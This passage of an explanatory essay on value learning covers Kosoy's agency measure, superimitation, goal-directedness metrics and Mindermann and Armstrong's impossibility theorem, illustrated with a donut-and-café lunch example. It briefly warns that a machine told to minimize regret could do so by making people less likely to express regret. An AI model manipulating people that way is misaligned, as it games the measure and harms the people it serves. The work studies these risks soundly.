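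ADAM gives a policy π the score

g(π) = sup_{U, M} [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ with at least as much expected utility as π. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language. It determines which worlds the agent initially considers simple and therefore likely, the role that ζ played in the earlier definition. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the language together. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. The first term is large if the policy is hard to match, and the second penalizes contrived explanations.

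Kosoy lists four properties of this measure:

- AIXI's policy has an infinite score, since no computable policy can match it.
- A computable policy scores at most about K(π). Kosoy suggests thinking of g as the number of bits in the description of a policy that contribute to its agency.
- There are computable policies with scores as high as you like, in which nearly all of those bits contribute.
- Changing the programming language used to measure complexity changes the score by no more than a fixed amount.

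The second property holds because a policy always does as well as itself, so the minimum can't be higher than K(π). The fourth is the main advantage over an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. That score can depend enormously on the choice of language. For some languages, AIXI has the highest possible score even though it repeats one action forever, because its prior gives a lot of weight to the possibility that any other action would lead to an inescapable hell.

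ADAM has two variants. The first replaces the simplest matching policy with the chance that a random policy matches, as in the formula for g(π | U). The second averages over utility functions and languages instead of looking for the best ones. Apart from a constant, neither the original score nor the second variant is ever lower than the first variant. Kosoy does not know whether all three are equivalent. She slightly prefers the original because she has not been able to establish the full third property for the others.

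For inferring values, she starts with a narrower version in which the observer knows the agent's prior:

g₀(π) = sup_U [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The agent's possible goals are the utility functions that reach this maximum or come close. A utility function that only rewards following π takes about K(π) bits to describe, so its score is about zero at best. Kosoy therefore disagrees with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who argue that such functions make it essentially impossible to infer values from behavior alone. She agrees that nobody can find a definite utility function for a rock, but expects the answer to become more stable as the degree of agency rises.

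The donut example suggests a limit to this reply. Penalizing complexity rules out goals invented from scratch to match the behavior, but not a short exception added to a reasonable goal. "Health, except donuts" scored as well as health did, without being a copy of the whole policy.

### Where human error comes in

These formulas represent errors only indirectly. If a person makes mistakes, their policy achieves less expected utility, so more policies can match it and g falls. The observer doesn't have to know what kind of mistakes the person made.

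Kosoy argues that the irrational part of human behavior is not a basic fact about what people prefer, because people usually change their behavior once they learn that it is irrational. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she attributes the irrationality to some combination of three sources.

One source is limited computation or information, as with the city visitor who forgets where the restaurants are. The bounded version of the theory accounts for limited computation by penalizing the use of time and memory, and ζ can include a person's lack of information.

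Another is error that disappears in the long run. A newcomer to a city will have some bad lunches while finding out which restaurants are good. If the average loss per lunch after n lunches is proportional to 1/√n, it will fall to a tenth of its original size after 100 lunches and a hundredth after 10,000. Mathematicians who study learning often describe an algorithm by what it achieves in the long run, and an observer could describe a person the same way.

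The last source is noise, or some other influence outside what Kosoy calls the cognitive algorithm. Someone whose hand slips while ordering from a touchscreen has not made a bad decision. An observer who could separate the decision from the slip would apply the theory only to the decision.

A lunch walker may know the street well, know how the afternoon will go and still eat the donut, and it is hard to say which source of error would explain this. The walker has the relevant information and needs almost no computation to use it. The error doesn't shrink with experience either, since the walker may go on stopping for donuts for years. The remaining source is an influence from outside the cognitive algorithm. The smell of donuts could be one, but the observer would need to know where the algorithm ends, and the formulas don't specify that. If cravings are inside the algorithm, they are part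 of the policy, which is used in the formulas to infer the goal.

### Pursuing the same goal better

Kosoy wants to infer a person's utility function so that a machine can act on it more competently than the person does. In what she calls *superimitation*, the machine receives the policy of another agent, the original, and has to pursue the same goals significantly better. She contrasts this with most inverse reinforcement learning, where the machine usually aims only to match the person, or to improve only by making fewer random errors.

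In the 20-decision example, an ordinary imitator would copy the 17 healthy choices and the three donuts. A superimitator that had inferred the goal "health" would decline the donuts and might suggest a better diet than any the person had thought of. One that had inferred "health, except donuts" would suggest the better diet and also provide the donuts.

A machine can presumably infer the utility function almost perfectly only as g approaches infinity, but an agent with infinite g already behaves optimally and can't be improved on. With a finite g, the machine could improve on the agent's behavior, but errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy has suggested resolving the remaining ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. A cautious helper could improve the diet, which is good under both readings, and leave the donuts alone. An arbitrary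 choice looks much less acceptable here, because the helper might then override something the person really wants.

Kosoy therefore gives the machine an advantage over the original. The machine could have more actions and observations, but if the utility function is defined over observations, it might satisfy the function by having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves, without benefiting the person. She prefers to give the machine more computing power, so that it can run calculations that the original runs too slowly or can't run at all. A person who loses at chess because they can see only three moves ahead could then get help from a machine that has the same goal and looks further ahead.

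Superimitation also assumes the machine has the person's entire policy, which records of behavior reveal only in part. Kosoy acknowledges that it isn't obvious where the policy begins and ends. Its inputs could be light on the retina or signals reaching the brain, and it's unclear whether a person's inner monologue counts as behavior.

Kosoy proposes that the machine consider many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it would work out which computations the universe is running, use an agency measure to find the ones that are agents, and identify the user among them by their close causal contact with the machine. It would then infer the user's utility function and choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses. The machine would consider only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants.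 Kosoy describes this plan as informal and does not yet have an algorithm for it.

### The uniqueness conjecture

The plan depends on whether a highly competent policy determines its utility function. Kosoy proposed a precise statement of this for the ideal case. Suppose that the prior is known and that one policy π* is exactly what AIXI would do for each of two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. She conjectured that U₁ and U₂ must be *locally equivalent*. This means that around any possible history there is a set of similar histories, sharing a long enough beginning, on which

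U₁ = αU₂ + β, with α > 0

Here α and β are constants that may differ from one set of histories to another. This β is not the rationality parameter. Changing the constants changes only the unit and zero point of the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The conjecture allows this because it does not affect choices between those histories.

The conjecture is false as stated. Kosoy gave a counterexample in reply to a reader's question. Take any action that π* never chooses, and let U₂ equal U₁ everywhere except after that action, where U₂ is zero. Since zero is the lowest possible utility, π* is still optimal. But U₂ loses any distinction U₁ makes between good and bad histories after that action. For example, someone who never enters a casino gives no evidence about which games they would enjoy there. This matters for superimitation because a machine with more computing power may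 discover that an option the person always avoided is worth taking.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, and not on actions.
- Use only instrumental rewards, which depend on how the world would respond to the agent's future actions.
- Compare U₁ and U₂ only on histories that π* can produce. Kosoy warns that this may be too weak for superimitation.
- Require π* to act optimally even after actions it would never take. It is unclear how to extend this to agents with a finite g.

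Another comment showed that the first repair is not enough by itself. Suppose there are two possible observations, a good lunch and a bad one, and let k be the number of good lunches before the first bad one. Define

U₁ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and U₂ = 1 − 3⁻ᵏ

Both functions depend only on observations and increase with k. If one action always makes the next lunch more likely to be good, always taking it is optimal for both. But no fixed α and β can turn one function into the other for long runs of good lunches. Since both functions approach 1, α + β would have to equal 1, and then α would have to be (3/2)ᵏ, which changes with every additional lunch.

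The two functions would lead a helper to different decisions. Suppose the helper can either guarantee exactly one good lunch or offer a 60 percent chance of an endless run of good lunches, with none otherwise. The guaranteed lunch is worth 0.5 under U₁ and 0.67 under U₂, while the gamble is worth 0.6 under both. The helper should therefore gamble only for someone with U₁, even though people with either function would have behaved identically in the original choices.

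This second counterexample uses a very simple policy with a low degree of agency, so it does not rule out a version of the conjecture limited to policies with infinite g₀. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain but had not found an example.

Kosoy had earlier proposed a weaker conjecture that would be enough for many purposes. It allows two utility functions to fit the same highly competent policy as long as the best behavior for one is nearly the best for the other, so a helper could act on either. She thinks her formal statement of that conjecture is false too, although another version may be true.

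### Other open questions

Researchers know little about how ADAM behaves beyond the four listed properties. Kosoy conjectures that random processes rarely produce agency, so a policy generated by coin flips would on average score at most about the complexity of the process that produced it. She also asks how closely spaced the possible scores are, and how high a policy can score if it has only n internal states. Such a policy takes at most about n log n bits to describe, and its score can't be much higher than that, but nobody has shown whether any policy comes close to this limit.

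The approach is also hard to use in practice. No program can calculate description complexity in general, so an observer can't simply compute g from a person's behavior. The bounded version avoids some of this difficulty, but it needs penalties for using time and memory, and a prior rich enough to describe the real world yet simple enough to compute with. Kosoy calls such a prior a "frugal universal prior" and is still looking for one. The explicit-bias models, by contrast, have already produced estimates from real people's behavior.

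The part of the plan that identifies agents in the physical world has had a different problem. It relies on the framework introduced in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, in which an agent cares about which computations the universe is running. Kosoy explained on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that such an agent can only be happier when more programs run. It can't want a particular program not to run, even one that amounts to a person suffering. Human preferences plainly aren't like that. Kosoy has since added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* saying that she and her colleagues now have a seemingly satisfactory solution. They have also renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism, and the plan based on it Computational Superimitation.

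In a later review of progress on the agenda, Kosoy lists work on learning algorithms, on interactions between several agents and on agents that reason about their own computations, but no new theorem about the agency measure. More recent papers by Kosoy and her collaborators concern online learning, in which an algorithm makes predictions as data arrive, and decision-making under uncertainty about which model is right. These results could eventually help with the frugal prior, but they do not help answer the uniqueness question.

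## Whether poor performance means a weak goal

Kosoy's measure gives a person a low degree of agency for any goal they serve badly. This could mislead an observer, because people can care a great deal about something and still be bad at it. Someone who loses every game of chess has zero bits of agency for winning, however hard they try, because every other policy does at least as well. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related point that a brain has no less capacity for agency just because the body can't carry out the actions it intends.

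### The wasp and the losing player

In *Goal-directedness*, Morgan Rogers describes a wasp that flies into a trap containing sugar water and can't get out. The natural explanation is that the wasp wants sugar. But an observer who assumes that wasps are good at getting what they want would expect a wasp that wants sugar to collect it and leave. The explanation that the wasp wants to end up in the trap fits what happened better and is about as simple, so it ranks higher on most reasonable ways of scoring explanations.

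Rogers's other example is a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent. Suppose the player wins 30 games out of 100, and an observer assumes that players get the result they want 90 percent of the time. The observer would then put the odds that this player wants to lose at 9⁴⁰ to one, or about 10³⁸ to one.

More evidence would help in both cases. A player who wanted to lose could give away the queen early and would hardly ever win 30 games. A wasp that wanted to end up in traps would also fly into traps without sugar. But the observer still needs to explain why a wasp that wants sugar, or a player who wants to win, does so badly.

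Rogers proposes adding the agent's limits to the explanation. The limits can affect reasoning, knowledge or beliefs:

- A weak chess program may examine only a few positions per move and judge them by counting pieces. If it takes a pawn and is in checkmate five moves later, that is what we would expect from a program with these limits that was trying to win.
- An animal may be unable to tell sweet berries, worth +2, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If more than about one berry in fifty is poisonous, it does best to avoid both kinds, although it would gain from eating the sweet ones.
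- A wasp may overestimate its chance of getting out of a trap. Flying in then makes sense if it wants to take food back to the nest.

The observer starts with a description of the real world and adds the ways the agent's beliefs differ from it. These differences count toward the complexity of the explanation, as do the agent's goal and the limits on its reasoning. The description of the real world doesn't count, because all the competing explanations share it.

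This remedy reintroduces explicit bias models. The chess program's short search is a planning horizon, and the wasp's mistake about the trap is a false belief, like that of the person who walks to a closed noodle shop. An observer who left false beliefs out of the model would again have trouble explaining the wasp's behavior.

A longer list creates a different problem, because a contrived goal or belief can explain any behavior, and Rogers conjectures that complicated enough limits on knowledge or reasoning could too. The description of the agent's reasoning can also make the goal irrelevant. For example, "it flies toward the smell of sugar" predicts the wasp's behavior equally well whatever goal the observer attaches to it. Rogers thinks this may be the crux of the problem.

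### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare explanations that use a goal with explanations that don't. A *device* is a system that the observer describes directly by how it responds to its inputs, and an *agent* is one that the observer describes by the utility function it pursues. If both descriptions are equally likely in advance, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

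The agent takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε and any other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the calculation averages over all values from zero to one.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. They modeled the triangle either as an agent whose goal is to reach one of the balloons or as a device that reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it.

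| Behavior | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, even though the triangle wasted 30 steps. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon made up for the inefficient route. A system can therefore have a high probability of being an agent without performing well, though it must make some progress toward the goal.

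In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The observer classified it as a device at first, but clearly as an agent once the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

Averaging over ε has a surprising effect when there are only two options. If the agent makes T choices and gets k of them right, the probability of that sequence is

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

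where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k choices out of T. Ten right choices in a row have a probability of 1/11, and so do ten wrong ones. The lunch walker's eight donuts and two café meals have a probability of 1/495 whether the walker prefers donuts or the café.

An observer using this model would avoid the Boltzmann observer's confident mistake about the walker, but would learn nothing about which lunch the walker wants. This is because ε can be greater than one half, so the model includes agents that usually choose the worse option. The effect is much weaker on the grid, where there are four possible moves and several are usually wrong.

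### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the predictions of a goal-based model with random guessing. In a Markov decision process, it is

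MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ (ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ)) ]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, and π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for the utility function U with rationality parameter β. At step t, the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ from nₜ available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts that action, and the second measures how well a random guess would. E_π averages over what the agent does, and the observer picks the β that gives the highest total. The scale of the utility function doesn't affect this total, because β can adjust to it.

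With one choice between two options, the best-fitting model reproduces the agent's choice probabilities exactly. If someone chooses the café on 80 percent of walks, their score for wanting the café is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

| Chance of choosing the café | MEG for wanting the café | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
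| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Someone who never reaches the café scores as high as someone who always does, because β can be negative here. When it is, the model predicts that the agent will favor worse options. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this fits the idea of the score as a measure of how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. They also describe a signed version, in which anyone who does worse than chance gets a negative score.

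Neither version solves the problem of the lunch walker who prefers the café but stops for a donut on 80 percent of walks. Without the sign, the walker scores 0.19 both for wanting the café and for wanting donuts. With the sign, the café score is negative, so the observer would conclude that the walker is avoiding the café. If the walker stopped for a donut on only half of the walks, both goals would score zero.

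MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. They measured the MEG of policies that pursued the goal but sometimes acted at random, both for the real goal and for the best-fitting goal that a neural network could find.

| Chance of a random action | MEG for the real goal | MEG for the best goal found |
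|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as the agent gets more careless, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. The difference between the columns is more worrying for value inference. Even with only 10 percent random actions, another goal scored more than ten times as high as the one the policy was pursuing, so an observer looking for the highest-scoring goal would have picked the wrong one. The other goal probably scored higher because the random actions were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, while an agent in the MEG model makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

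Their other experiment varied how easy the goal was, using policies that made no mistakes. When the goal was a single square, the policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When any of three squares would do, the score fell to 16.8, and with four it rose slightly to 18.9. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its behavior better. Similarly, a person who would be happy with any decent lunch but always goes to the closest restaurant could seem to care about that restaurant in particular.

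### Separating effort from ability

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that such measures confuse aiming at a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse searching a maze that contains no cheese can't do better than a mouse wandering at random. MEG gives a score of zero for any goal the agent can't affect, so both mice score zero, even though the searching mouse may still want cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that the goal is absent.

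Performance is even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. If two mice are competing for cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse could have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead its rival.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with these abilities − random performance)

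Suppose a chess player is capable of winning at most 30 of 100 games against a certain opponent, and would win none by moving at random. If the player wins 30 games, they get the full score of 1 despite losing most of the time. If they win 15, they get 0.5.

The researchers tested language models on stacking blocks. They estimated each model's abilities from simpler tasks and then gave it a larger task that combined them. One of the simpler tasks was measuring blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and most then failed to arrange the blocks in the best way. The models therefore performed poorly partly because they didn't use abilities they had.

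For the lunch walker, the score depends on what we count the walker as able to do. The walker averages 2 points per lunch by the undiscounted totals, while choosing at random averages 5. If the walker could go past the shop every day, the best possible average would be 10, and the score would be (2 − 5)/(10 − 5) = −0.6. If giving in on 80 percent of walks is the best the walker can manage, the score is 1. The observer can choose between these scores only by deciding whether temptation limits what the walker can do or reveals what the walker wants, which is the question the measure was supposed to help answer.

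Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also warn that consistent failure may come from limited ability. They had a language model move through mazes toward a goal square, and its accuracy fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls. In a maze with a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the useless key on 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. An observer who didn't know the instructions might have concluded that it wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues therefore also examine the model's internal representations.

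### Whose agency, and for what?

All these scores depend on decisions the observer makes before measuring anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of any measurement of agency. They call the necessary decisions a *reference frame*, which has four parts:

- a boundary between the agent and its surroundings
- a set of causal variables for deciding whether the agent is the source of its own actions
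- a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful
- a choice of which changes in behavior count as adapting

For example, an observer could treat a walking stick as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could count as pursuing the goal of 20 degrees, unless the observer has a reason to reject such goals. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to future work.

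If they are right, a person's degree of agency depends on what the observer counts as part of the agent. As with Kosoy's cognitive algorithm, the observer has to decide whether the lunch walker's cravings are inside the agent. If the cravings are outside, they are obstacles, and the walker may be pursuing the café lunch fairly well in difficult conditions. Similarly, someone who asks their partner to order lunch for them might do badly when considered alone but very well when considered together with their partner.

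Some answers may still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame can measure it and agree. Observers could likewise agree on a degree of agency if they specified the frame. Choosing a frame is harder. Abel and colleagues leave that problem open, though they suggest that we could compare frames by how well they help us predict and explain behavior. That may not be enough for value inference, because a frame that treats cravings as part of the agent could predict the walker's lunches well and still lead a helper to buy donuts.

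### Competent at work, poor at saving

Even with a fixed boundary around the person, a single number may not be enough to describe their behavior. Suppose an accountant gets 19 of 20 decisions right at work but, in 20 decisions about whether to save or spend, saves only five times. Suppose also that saving would serve the accountant's goals, and that every right choice is worth the same amount. The signed version of MEG gives an average of 0.49 per decision for work and −0.13 for saving. For all 40 decisions together, it gives 0.02, as if the accountant chose almost at random, which describes neither the work decisions nor the saving decisions.

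Assuming the same competence everywhere can also lead to false conclusions about values. If the observer assumes that the accountant chooses correctly 95 percent of the time at home as well as at work, the 15 decisions to spend and five to save favor a preference for spending by about six trillion to one (19¹⁰). If the observer assumes the accountant is right only 55 percent of the time about savings, the odds fall to about 7 to 1. Letting competence vary by domain removes most of the false confidence, but the observer still leans toward the wrong answer.

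Someone's competence at work can rule out some explanations for their poor performance elsewhere. If an accountant who calculates compound interest for clients all day fails to save for retirement, the reason can't be that the arithmetic is too hard. Other explanations remain, such as temptation, a false belief about future income, or not caring much about retirement.

There is some evidence that agency is a general trait. Everitt and colleagues found that the language models they tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. But the tasks all involved stacking blocks, and some models that fully used their abilities on one task did not do so on others. The study is also weak evidence about people, whose reliability can differ a lot between tasks, as it did between comparisons and demonstrations in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment.

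It therefore seems reasonable to let a person's degree of agency vary by domain, as long as the observer doesn't choose the domains to fit the results. Otherwise the observer could treat the donut shop as its own domain and conclude that the lunch walker is highly competent at getting donuts. An observer could avoid this by defining domains before looking at the choices, for example by the skills each requires or by how soon people discover their mistakes. An accountant may hear about an error at work within a week, but may not notice the effects of saving too little until thirty years later.

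## Whether behavior alone can separate a mistake from a value

Even complete data on an accountant's behavior might not show whether her overspending is a mistake. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it is still far from solved.

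Mindermann and Armstrong prove a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) showing why a complete table of an agent's behavior is not enough to separate its mistakes from its values.

### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person with two components. The *planner* p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The reward function R represents what the person wants. A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the person does.

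Suppose the lunch walker always takes a donut at the shop door and always picks the café when ordering a day ahead. At least five pairs fit this policy.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better lunch, but takes any donut within reach | The café is better | Keep donuts away |
| Picks the worse lunch, but takes any donut within reach | The donut is better | Bring donuts every day |
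| Always picks the better lunch | The donut is better at the door, the café when ordering ahead | Support both choices |
| Always picks the worse lunch | The café is better at the door, the donut when ordering ahead | Reverse both choices |
| Carries out these two habits whatever the reward | All lunches are worth the same | Nothing in particular |

All five pairs predict the same choices, so watching the walker for longer can't help us choose between them. The second pair is the first with both components reversed. Mindermann and Armstrong write −p for the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The third and fourth pairs are related in the same way. One has a fully rational planner, and the other has a fully anti-rational planner with the opposite reward.

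The indifferent planner in the last row is enough to prove the theorem. Every policy has a planner that carries it out whatever the reward, so even the complete table of behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

Bayes' rule runs into the same problem. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where P(p) is how likely the observer thinks each planner is before seeing any behavior. Without P(p), the likelihood is undefined. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

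Other ambiguities in value inference are milder. Changing the units of a reward function doesn't change which options a person prefers. If a person acts optimally, an observer who has seen them in too few situations can resolve the uncertainty by watching them in enough others. Observing more situations doesn't necessarily help if the person is irrational, because a planner indifferent to reward can carry out a policy that covers many situations as easily as one that covers few.

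The theorem also has consequences for a helper who acts on a guess. The *regret* of a policy π under a reward function R is how much worse π does than the best policy for R. Whatever policy the helper picks,

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half of the worst regret that any policy could have. To see why the bound holds, take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The helper's policy scores in the lower half of the range either for this function or for its negative, and the observed behavior doesn't rule out either one.

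Suppose a helper picks lunch for a person who values one of two options, the café or a donut, at +1 and the other at −1. If the helper picks the café and the person wanted a donut, the regret is 2. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 whichever lunch the person wanted, and no method can guarantee a lower expected regret. This limit applies only to guarantees, so a helper with good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others could still do well on average.

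### What a preference for simplicity can do

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this preference doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, even though that explanation looks contrived.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's complete policy is 10,000 bits long. A program for any compatible pair must be nearly as long, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of these pairs:

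- a planner that carries out the policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else

Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. If the extra lines take 50 bits, none of the three needs more than 10,050 bits.

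They prove that in any programming language where the steps for building the degenerate pairs add at most c bits, those pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R). The proofs are short and depend mostly on this condition on the language. The condition is plausible for ordinary languages, where a simple loop can pick the highest reward. It fails for some artificial ones, such as a language in which a single symbol stands for the correct pair.

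They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgments about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. One of their three arguments is that human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

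Another argument is that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one set of judgments therefore seems to require information that isn't in the policy. The last argument is that people have searched for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

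If the sensible pair took 500 more bits to describe than the policy, an observer who gave each pair a prior probability proportional to 2^(−length) would favor a degenerate pair by at least 2⁴⁵⁰ to one. In an online exchange with Armstrong, a critic objected that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex, and that the policy is complex too. The shortest way to generate the policy might be to run the person's real planner on their real reward. A search for the simplest pair would then find the sensible one before any degenerate pair, because every degenerate pair contains the policy.

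Armstrong replied that the sensible pair determines both the behavior and how far each decision falls short of the best one, and that nobody has found a simple way to calculate that shortfall from the behavior. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but the critic is right that it isn't a proof. Even if the critic's hypothesis is true, the shortest program may not have a component that is clearly the reward, and the observer would still have to decide whether a craving for donuts belongs in the reward.

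The critic also doubted that reversing both components causes a special problem, because physicists could likewise twist any theory and then cancel out the twist, yet a preference for simplicity works well in physics. Two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for prediction, but a helper takes the reward out of the pair and pursues it without the planner. A helper who has picked (−p, −R) will therefore do the opposite of what the person wants. Armstrong makes a related point in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and goals to people to predict them, whereas Armstrong attributes preferences to people to satisfy those preferences.

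Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, consider a measure that counts running time as well as length. The indifferent planner still counts as simple, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. They sketch a proof that the other two degenerate pairs do too, provided the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but allow other contrived pairs that split the complexity more evenly.

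### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which favor one planner–reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Observation can't supply these assumptions, because the pairs predict the same observations. The observer can include them in the prior over pairs.

Researchers routinely make such assumptions, often without stating them. The noise view assumes that β isn't negative, which excludes people who systematically prefer worse options. Evans and colleagues' model for the donut walks allowed six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann think it unsurprising that inference worked well with so few planners. They don't mean this as a criticism, since nobody could infer values without some such restriction.

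Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of someone at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative". The person says "N, O, A", swears, says they got it wrong, turns red and looks at the floor. If the observer treats these reactions only as more behavior, the theorem applies, and the observer can't rule out that the person wanted to misspell the word and then blush. An observer who assumes that shame and regret are evidence of failure can conclude that the person wanted to spell it correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that simplicity then becomes useful, because it is simpler to suppose that most incidents of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

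This assumption would help with a walker who complains about the donut every afternoon. But the café meal is dull, and a walker who grumbles while eating it may be expressing regret too, so the observer has to decide which regret counts. People also apologize for things they would happily do again, so regret can be only one piece of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against having a machine minimize regret, since it could do that by making people less likely to express regret.

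In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes the broader assumption that one person's model of another gives information about the other's preferences and rationality. Most people agree that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using similar mental machinery to understand themselves and one another.

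Armstrong gives three cases in which someone pays more for one box of chocolates than another. In the first, the person has just been thinking about a higher number. In the second, the seller of the cheaper box was rude. In the third, the more expensive chocolates taste better. He expects nearly everyone to call the first a bias and the third a preference, and to disagree about the second. In all three, one detail changes and the price changes with it, so people must be using something besides the pattern of behavior to tell the cases apart.

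Shared judgment is most useful where people already agree. The judges in Evans and colleagues' study split almost evenly on whether the lunch walker preferred the café, so their judgments would do little to help an observer infer this walker's preference. People could also agree and be wrong, if they all fail to notice the same biases in themselves.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

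If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would need to know what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to establish for a human brain. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand would also help in practice, but the observer would still have to assume that she isn't trying to lose.

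### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy thinks her measure of agency avoids much of this problem. The simplicity prior that Mindermann and Armstrong consider adds the bits in the planner to the bits in the reward, so moving bits from one to the other doesn't change the total. Kosoy's score instead subtracts the bits in the goal from the bits needed to match the person.

Suppose the observer knows the person's beliefs, and a sensible goal takes 120 bits to describe. Suppose also that the person's policy takes 500 bits, as does the simplest policy that does equally well by that goal. With illustrative lengths for the other goals, the scores are roughly as follows.

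| Candidate goal | Bits needed to match the person | Bits in the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensible goal | 500 | 120 | 380 |
| Do exactly what the person does | 500 | 510 | −10 |
| Do anything but what the person does | 5 | 515 | −510 |
| Nothing matters | 5 | 5 | 0 |
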